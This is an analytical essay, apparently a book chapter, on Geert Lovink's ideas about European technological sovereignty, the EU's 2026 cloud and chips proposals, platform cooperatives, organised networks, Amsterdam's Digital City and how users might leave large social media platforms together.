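Francesca Bria, an innovation economist, is the best-known advocate of building European technology at every layer. Lovink called her a stacktivist in 2020. In their 2025 report, Bria and colleagues estimate that more than 80% of Europe's digital technology is imported and propose investing €300 billion over ten years. Their plan includes European chips, a shared cloud, systems for exchanging data and a preference for European suppliers in public purchasing. By comparison, the EU spends about $300 billion every year on IT products and services, mostly proprietary ones from the United States, according to Blancato's *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (2026). Like Lovink, the report rejects full self-sufficiency, calling it "neither feasible nor desirable". *Get over your X*, from the foreign policy think tank ECFR, is more modest and recommends "just enough"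 European capability in space, chips, cloud and AI.

Lovink praised EuroStack to de Angelis in November 2025 for showing how the levels of technology interrelate, "from apps to datacentres". He said nothing about its budget or policies, though some of them would suit him. An initial €10 billion would pay for demonstration projects, the pilots he had said were missing in 2023, but the report prioritises fields such as biotechnology, manufacturing, robotics and healthcare, not social networks. The plan also includes a digital identity wallet. Such a wallet need not depend on a central database, but it would be odd for a lifelong opponent of identity cards to support it without conditions.

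The Commission took up part of this agenda on 3 June 2026, when it proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act and a second Chips Act, along with strategies for open source and for AI in the energy sector. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists headline sums of €120 billion for semiconductors, €200 billion for data centres, €100 billion for cloud and AI, and €2 billion for open source, which is less than half a percent of the total. These sums are mostly targets, and the Commission expects public money to attract private investors.

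The cloud act would set four levels of sovereignty for services that hold public-sector data. According to Blancato, the big American cloud companies would already qualify for the lowest level and could reach the second through joint ventures with majority European ownership. The third would exclude them unless the Commission made an exception. Only the fourth would require full EU control, and it would cover about 1% of public-sector data. The proposal does not require buying European, because the Commission wanted to avoid American retaliation. France favours a European preference, while Germany wants a more inclusive approach. National governments would enforce the system, so American firms might win contracts in the more lenient countries. That risk is a good reason to share Lovink's doubts about the national level.

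In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Irion (2026) and Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future conclude that the act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to change it. About 70% of public-sector activities would fall under the lowest level. The sovereignty assessment would cover software but not hardware, although the two kinds of dependence are closely connected. Lovink had praised EuroStack for making this sort of connection visible.

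The act may still change. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), updated on 18 November, still lists it as a proposal and reports that several European organisations support it, while others, mostly non-European, call it discriminatory. Members of the European Parliament want it to increase Europe's control over essential technologies and help its tech industry grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans* reports that the telecom lobby group Connect Europe welcomes the direction of the Parliament's draft but has reservations about binding private operators of critical services to the sovereignty rules.

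In July 2026, Lovink complained to Çolak that policy did not build viable alternatives to platforms. He did not mention the package, which had been published a month earlier. Taken literally, the complaint leaves out hundreds of billions of euros in planned investment. It is fair if he meant social media, because almost none of that money is meant for services that would replace Instagram or TikTok.

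### European industry or replaceable infrastructure

People who want European digital sovereignty disagree about what it is for. The EuroStack campaign, which says it has more than 500 signatories, takes an industrial view. Its *Again, and Again* (August 2026) argues that sovereignty is mainly about building infrastructure, investing and capturing value so that Europe's productivity can recover, and not about protecting "our democracy, our values". Bria puts far more weight on democracy and wants technology that serves Europe's social model and climate goals. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who organised an early EuroStack event with Bria in Brussels, has lost patience with such additions. In *The 'Sovereignty' Narratives That Don't Help Europe* (2026), she complains of "sovereignty overload", with everyone attaching a favourite topic to the word.

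Leenaars, by contrast, told Ströbele Romero that users' ability to leave makes an owner honest, and that a European address does not. He therefore cares about whether people can control and replace a technology. NLnet supports open-source projects at every layer of the stack, including Mastodon, with grants of €5,000 to €50,000. It has funded more than 1,450 projects on a budget of around €15 million a year. Much of that money came from an EU programme that has since ended, and in the 2026 interview he saw no new EU money for 2027.

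The two camps disagree most sharply about a hypothetical European Google. The industrial camp thinks it would bring investment and protect Europe from an American order to cut off services, while Leenaars thinks it would be another dependency. He has the better argument about software, which anyone can copy and improve cheaply once the code is open. His argument is less convincing for chip factories and large data centres, which small grants cannot build, and he himself wants Europe to make its own chips.

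Lovink's statements place him closer to Leenaars. He proposed to Scolari a modular approach, with tools that people can adapt to local and cultural circumstances, and a European monopoly would not fit that approach. But he is a difficult ally for Leenaars, because NLnet's whole method depends on open code. Lovink spoke in 2023 of the "moral bankruptcy" of open source and free software, and in 2024 he called both terms compromised. He also worries more than Leenaars about scale. He thinks Europe has plenty of prototypes but lacks the small and medium-sized institutions that could spread them. Leenaars would probably also object to Lovink's recommendation of Signal, since Leenaars named it as a service that a single manager could switch off.

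### Growing without venture capital

In August 2024 Lovink told Wangerin that European social media sovereignty was "entirely doable". He said that building a social network was no longer very difficult, and that Europeans needed confidence that they could fix the problem in a few years. Two years later he told Çolak that a European solution without venture capital "will remain niche and go nowhere", however good it was.

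These statements are partly compatible. Europe may be able to build a good social network and still fail to attract many people to it. Mastodon, for example, has worked for years but remains far smaller than X. In 2024 Lovink also said that Brussels would first have to be freed from its lobbyists. His timetable is harder to defend, because a service that can grow only in what he calls an evolutionary way is unlikely to give Europe sovereignty over social media within a few years.

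Lovink's answer in 2026 was to decouple finance from technology. If this means ending venture capital in technology altogether, it could let new European services compete with new American ones on more equal terms. But it would do little about Meta and Google, which already have their users and can pay for expansion out of profits.

It could also mean that public money should replace venture capital, which would bring Lovink closer to Bria. She points out that American technology relied on decades of state funding, including for the research behind the internet, GPS and touchscreens. But she does not want to separate finance from technology. She used to run Italy's national innovation fund, which invests state-backed venture capital, and she wants Europe to have more patient investors with public goals. Lovink has not said whether he would accept that. The Commission's plan to attract private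 capital with public funds would tie finance and technology even more closely together.

Lovink told Çolak that an "infrastructure approach" could help, and that technology should go back to being a practical tool. A social network judged as infrastructure would not need to grow quickly to succeed, just as a water company does not. It would still need enough users, though, because its usefulness to each person depends on others joining, whereas a water pipe is useful to a household whether or not the neighbours have one. Interoperability would help, but Europe would have to impose it on the large platforms by law, and Lovink has little faith in such laws.

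## Cooperatives, cities and self-organised networks

Lovink puts more hope in people who run their own technology than in laws that would open up the existing platforms. His two main ideas about how such people could work together are "free cooperation", a way of sharing work without a boss, and the "organised network", a small online group built to get something done.

### From free cooperation to platform cooperatives

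Lovink developed the idea of free cooperation with Trebor Scholz, a media scholar at the New School in New York. In December 2016 he told Remo Bassetti that collaboration happens in a team, often under a boss, while in free cooperation people organise themselves. Lovink and Scholz held an event on the idea in Buffalo and published *The Art of Free Cooperation* in 2007.

The book drew on the German political writer Christoph Spehr, who set a stricter test. For Spehr, cooperation is free if its members can question every rule, and if anyone can leave and the resulting loss is bearable and roughly equal for all. Facebook fails this test because a user who closes an account may lose touch with hundreds of people, while Facebook loses almost nothing.

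A platform cooperative is an online service that its workers or users own and govern. Drivers who owned a taxi app, for example, could set its commission themselves. In the Platform Cooperativism Consortium's *Bringing the Platform Co-op "Rebel Cities" Together*, Scholz describes the platform cooperative movement as joining cooperatives and peer-to-peer projects with online labour markets, and insists on "communal ownership and democratic governance". Lovink told Bassetti that free cooperation lived on in this movement. He told Moorhead (2023) that free cooperation had led Scholz to found the movement, which Lovink called inspiring.

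The two ideas are less closely related than this history suggests, because free cooperation concerns how people work and a cooperative is a form of ownership. A cooperative with thousands of members will probably hire managers, while volunteers in a WhatsApp group can organise themselves without owning anything.

Platform cooperatives are also hard to reconcile with Lovink's attacks on platforms. In a 2020 essay, he mocked the widespread wish to run one's own platform as a neoliberal version of the old demand to own the whole bakery, not just a piece of the cake. He asked whether platforms should be dismantled or appropriated, and wrote that this discussion had yet to start. A driver-owned Uber would be an example of appropriation. Five years later, the publicity for *Platform Brutality* called for dismantling platforms, but Lovink has not made clear whether cooperatives would be an exception.

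### How large an organised network can be

Lovink developed the idea of the organised network with Ned Rossiter, a media theorist in Sydney. Lovink told Bassetti that such groups should respect the "Dunbar number", a supposed limit on how many people can maintain meaningful relationships with one another. He put it at 100 to 120, below the 150 usually associated with the anthropologist Robin Dunbar. He added that groups work really well with about 15 members.

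His 2020 essay describes these networks as "cells" with strong links between members, unlike the friends of friends who fill a social media feed. Members concentrate on common tasks rather than updating their profiles. In the early stages, they need to stay out of sight of trolls, algorithms and secret services. Lovink told Moorhead that such groups need tools for discussing and deciding things together. He accuses Silicon Valley of deliberately ignoring such tools for three decades.

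His own experience gives some support to the size limit. He told Schafer (2018) that the mailing list nettime changed when it passed 500 members in 1998. Strangers and trolls arrived, some people used the list to promote their own work, and a "crisis of governance" followed. Lovink and his co-founder Pit Schultz, who thought face-to-face meetings were essential, eventually left. Growth ended the informal group that Lovink valued, but nettime carried on without him and Schultz and had at least 7,000 members by 2018.

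### Socialised data centres

A group of 15 people cannot run a search engine. Bassetti also asked Lovink about the technology critic Evgeny Morozov's call in early 2015 to socialise data centres, moving them from private to collective control. Lovink said he supported the proposal and had been thrilled to read it. He also called the socialisation of Google and Facebook inevitable.

He then made a more modest proposal, that people prepare to transfer "the useful concepts that can be salvaged" from Silicon Valley into the commons, meaning resources that a community shares and looks after. He expected Silicon Valley to crumble as suddenly as central planning had in 1989. If Google collapsed, a public body that socialised its data centres would take over the buildings and servers. People who salvaged only its concepts might reuse its methods for searching the web or drawing maps, but they would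 still need machines to run them on. Lovink also imagined modern "monasteries" that would keep prototypes safe through a war or an economic collapse.

Lovink did not say who would own the machines or how the new owners would acquire them. Appealing to "the commons" does not settle either question, and by 2023 he had become wary of the term. He told Moorhead that it was "inherently vague", that expensive lawyers could end up monopolising it, and that he preferred to speak of free cooperation.

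### What Lovink says about cities

Lovink made his clearest statement about local ownership to Scolari in 2023, when he said that water, energy and fibre-optic networks should be in local or regional hands. He added food and health services, citing the pandemic. "Local hands" could mean a city council or a cooperative. Trinh (2025), in *The Digital City (De Digitale Stad) and the legacy of public domain*, reports that Lovink places public media between the state and corporations, with citizens, a foundation or a non-profit organisation as the owner.

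In November 2020, Lovink spoke at the festival of Decidim, free software that Barcelona's city council created so that residents could make proposals and vote on them. In Decidim's announcement of his talk, *Networks in the Age of Platform Capitalism*, he asks whether networks should scale up or down and whether people can take power and dismantle it at the same time. He does not mention city governments there or in his essay for the festival book (Monterde, Guardiola and colleagues, 2020), although one had created the platform. Lovink recommended organised networks, while Arnau Monterde, who worked for Barcelona City Hall, called in the same book for a planned transition to democratic technology.

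In FEED's *Geert Lovink, Institute of Network Cultures*, an interview from about 2019, Lovink complained that Amsterdam's politicians had put millions into cable television that nobody watched and had no plan for combining it with online video. He also said that local media need affordable places to meet, and that it would take a serious collapse of the property market to provide them. A city could help by renting out rooms cheaply, but he did not suggest this.

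Amsterdam once owned the kind of infrastructure Lovink wants in local hands. By the early 1980s the city had connected nearly every household to a cable network, which it ran as a public utility. It sold the network in the 1990s, and Lovink told Schafer that the sale was probably more significant than whether the Digital City had a future. The sale is a good argument for public infrastructure, but it also shows that local ownership does not protect the infrastructure if the local government wants to sell.

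### The Digital City

Lovink was one of the founders of the Digital City. In *Creating a Virtual Public*, Lovink (1995) explains that the cultural centre De Balie and the hackers' group Hack-Tic launched it in January 1994, around the municipal elections, as an experiment in relations between citizens and politics. People dialled in by modem for free email and discussion, and later for web pages grouped around themed "squares". It grew from 300 to 12,000 users in six weeks, according to the Dutch website INCT, though local politicians mostly stayed away.

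Lovink told Schafer that the city paid for the experiment at first. He has given two different accounts of what happened next. In Heise's *Amsterdam Public Digital Culture 2000*, he and Patrice Riemens wrote that neither Amsterdam nor the Dutch state would provide a regular subsidy and that the European Union also declined, so the Digital City lived on sponsorship, contract work and hosting for public bodies. But in a Dutch interview published by the Institute of Network Cultures (2022), Lovink said that it had depended heavily on municipal subsidies, which held back its growth once the internet had become commercial in 1998. The 2000 account is probably more reliable, because it is more detailed and closer to the events. Lovink may also have meant the same money both times, since the council was one of the Digital City's biggest customers.

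The founders of the Digital City planned for it to run for ten weeks and did not think through who should own the result. They later set up a non-profit foundation with a board of outsiders and no seats for users or staff. Lovink and Riemens wrote that the Digital City passed up an early chance at self-government in favour of an "executive" model. In December 1999 users learned that the management was turning it into a company. About 400 of them formed an association to save the public part, but their negotiations with the new owners failed, largely over control of the domain name dds.nl. In August 2001 the Digital City became an ordinary commercial internet provider.

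Besides bad governance, the Digital City faced competition from commercial services, which had begun to offer free email and web space, often of better quality. As a foundation, it could not take investors' money to keep up. It had a record 160,000 accounts in early 2000, but few people were still building home pages or discussing local affairs. Users with seats on the board might have prevented the privatisation, but they could not have stopped people from switching to Hotmail.

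Lovink and Riemens concluded that there was no point in waiting for governments or corporations to create a public digital culture. After the closure, Lovink drew the lesson that community networks should have several sources of income, such as membership fees and donations, and avoid long-term dependence on city hall. He argued that they also need a legal structure to stop a small group from privatising them. He called for experiments with internal democracy and shared ownership more than a decade before Scholz's movement took up much the same cause.

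When Trinh asked in 2025 what a new Digital City would need, Lovink recommended decentralised free software and something unique to Amsterdam, in Dutch or at least bilingual. He said the alternatives were "absolutely ready to finally scale up". He did not mention funding or governance, which had caused the original Digital City a lot of trouble.

### The problem of scale

Lovink told Moorhead that there may be too many alternatives, at least in fields such as software and agriculture, but that they operate on a minuscule scale. He calls the missing small and medium-sized institutions "middleware", a programming term for software that connects other programs, but he did not describe what they would do. Waag, the Amsterdam organisation that grew out of the Digital City, may be an example, since it runs a regular helpdesk for people looking for other social media.

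Lovink uses "scaling up" to mean spreading the modular tools he proposed to Scolari, rather than building one enormous service. He told Moorhead that preventing data collection requires smaller systems, and that shared protocols can connect people without putting a billion of them on the same website.

This sounds like a description of Mastodon, where separately run servers exchange messages. Lovink praised Mastodon in his 2020 essay for its "local timeline", which shows posts from everyone on a user's server, a middle ground between the user's contacts and the whole world. But in July 2023, the month of both interviews, he told Scolari that people should not fall back on federated or decentralised solutions, and it is hard to tell what he thinks a modular approach would do differently. By 2025 he was recommending federated and decentralised solutions again.

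Decidim is better evidence that modular tools can spread, and in this case a city did the job of the institutions Lovink says are missing. When Barcelona first used Decidim in 2016 to draw up a city plan, nearly 40,000 people took part and made more than 10,000 proposals. In 2021 residents used it to decide how to spend €30 million. Because the code is free, other organisations can run their own copies and switch on only the parts they need, such as surveys or budgets. More than 400 governments and organisations have done so, and the EU used it for its Conference on the Future of Europe.

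However, Decidim does not compete with Instagram. People use it because a public body has promised to consider what they say, and it can be useful even if none of their friends are on it. Its success is therefore weak evidence that a social network could spread in the same way.

The council also still decides what happens to most proposals. Francesca Musiani warned Lovink about this gap between technology and power in 2020, quoting the information scholar Phil Agre: "Architecture is politics, but should not be understood as a substitute for politics." On Mastodon, whoever runs a server can expel its users or shut it down. The Digital City was part of a far less centralised internet than today's, yet its directors could still privatise it. Small, modular systems need rules about who controls them, and a cooperative's statutes can provide these. Platform cooperatives may therefore matter more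 to Lovink's programme than the few sentences he gives them suggest.

### Leaving together

Even a well-governed alternative needs people to move to it. Lovink told de Angelis in November 2025 that nobody had found an effective way to get billions of users to leave voluntarily. He thought they would have to leave together, and that this would happen only "during a period of shock". He did not say what kind of shock. People would at least lose much less by leaving together, because their friends would come too.

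Lovink also wants to keep people from becoming dependent on whatever comes next, so he proposes treating technology as a set of tools "that we use and then put aside". People can close a map once they have found the street, but a social media feed has no natural end. This approach suits organised networks, which exist to get particular jobs done. It is less convincing for people who pick up their phones because they are lonely, a motive that Lovink told de Angelis should not be ignored. In 2020 he wrote that the era of technology as a tool was long over. He may have been describing the present then and stating an aim in 2025, but if the description was right, the aim will be hard to achieve.

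His view of shocks has varied too. In July 2023 he told Scolari that the acceleration of crises paradoxically does not bring change, but that same month he told Moorhead that the climate crisis would force divided activists to come together.

Shocks do seem to move people to other platforms, though not always to ones Lovink would like. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, Mastodon's monthly active users rose to about 2.5 million, but fell to about 1.8 million by early January. Around the American election of November 2024, Bluesky grew from about 13 million registered users to 20 million in a few weeks. Bluesky uses an open protocol but had raised venture capital.

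An obvious objection to Lovink's approach is that it postpones alternatives until a crisis whose timing nobody can choose. De Angelis raised this when he asked whether people should wait to leave en masse or could take smaller steps immediately. Lovink replied, "Just try stuff," and suggested services such as CryptPad, an encrypted alternative to Google Docs. He also pointed to the Facebook Museum, a temporary booth that the arts organisation SETUP installed in Utrecht's central station. Lovink (2026) put more weight on the present in *From Platform Brutality to Streaming Alternatives*, the summary of a talk he gave that June, and promised to identify "the exits already taking shape".

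This answer is reasonable, since people can flee only to services that already work. Mastodon could take in users leaving Twitter in 2022 because its developers and volunteers had been working on it for six years. But Lovink does not explain who should pay for the servers and staff in the meantime, and his public stack has the same funding problem.

Institutions leaving together may be an option between individual departures and a mass exodus. In January 2025, more than 60 German-speaking universities and research institutions announced that they were leaving X together. An institution can decide to leave at a single meeting and bring part of its audience along. If this works, the medium-sized institutions that Lovink finds missing could help people leave the platforms as well as build replacements for them.
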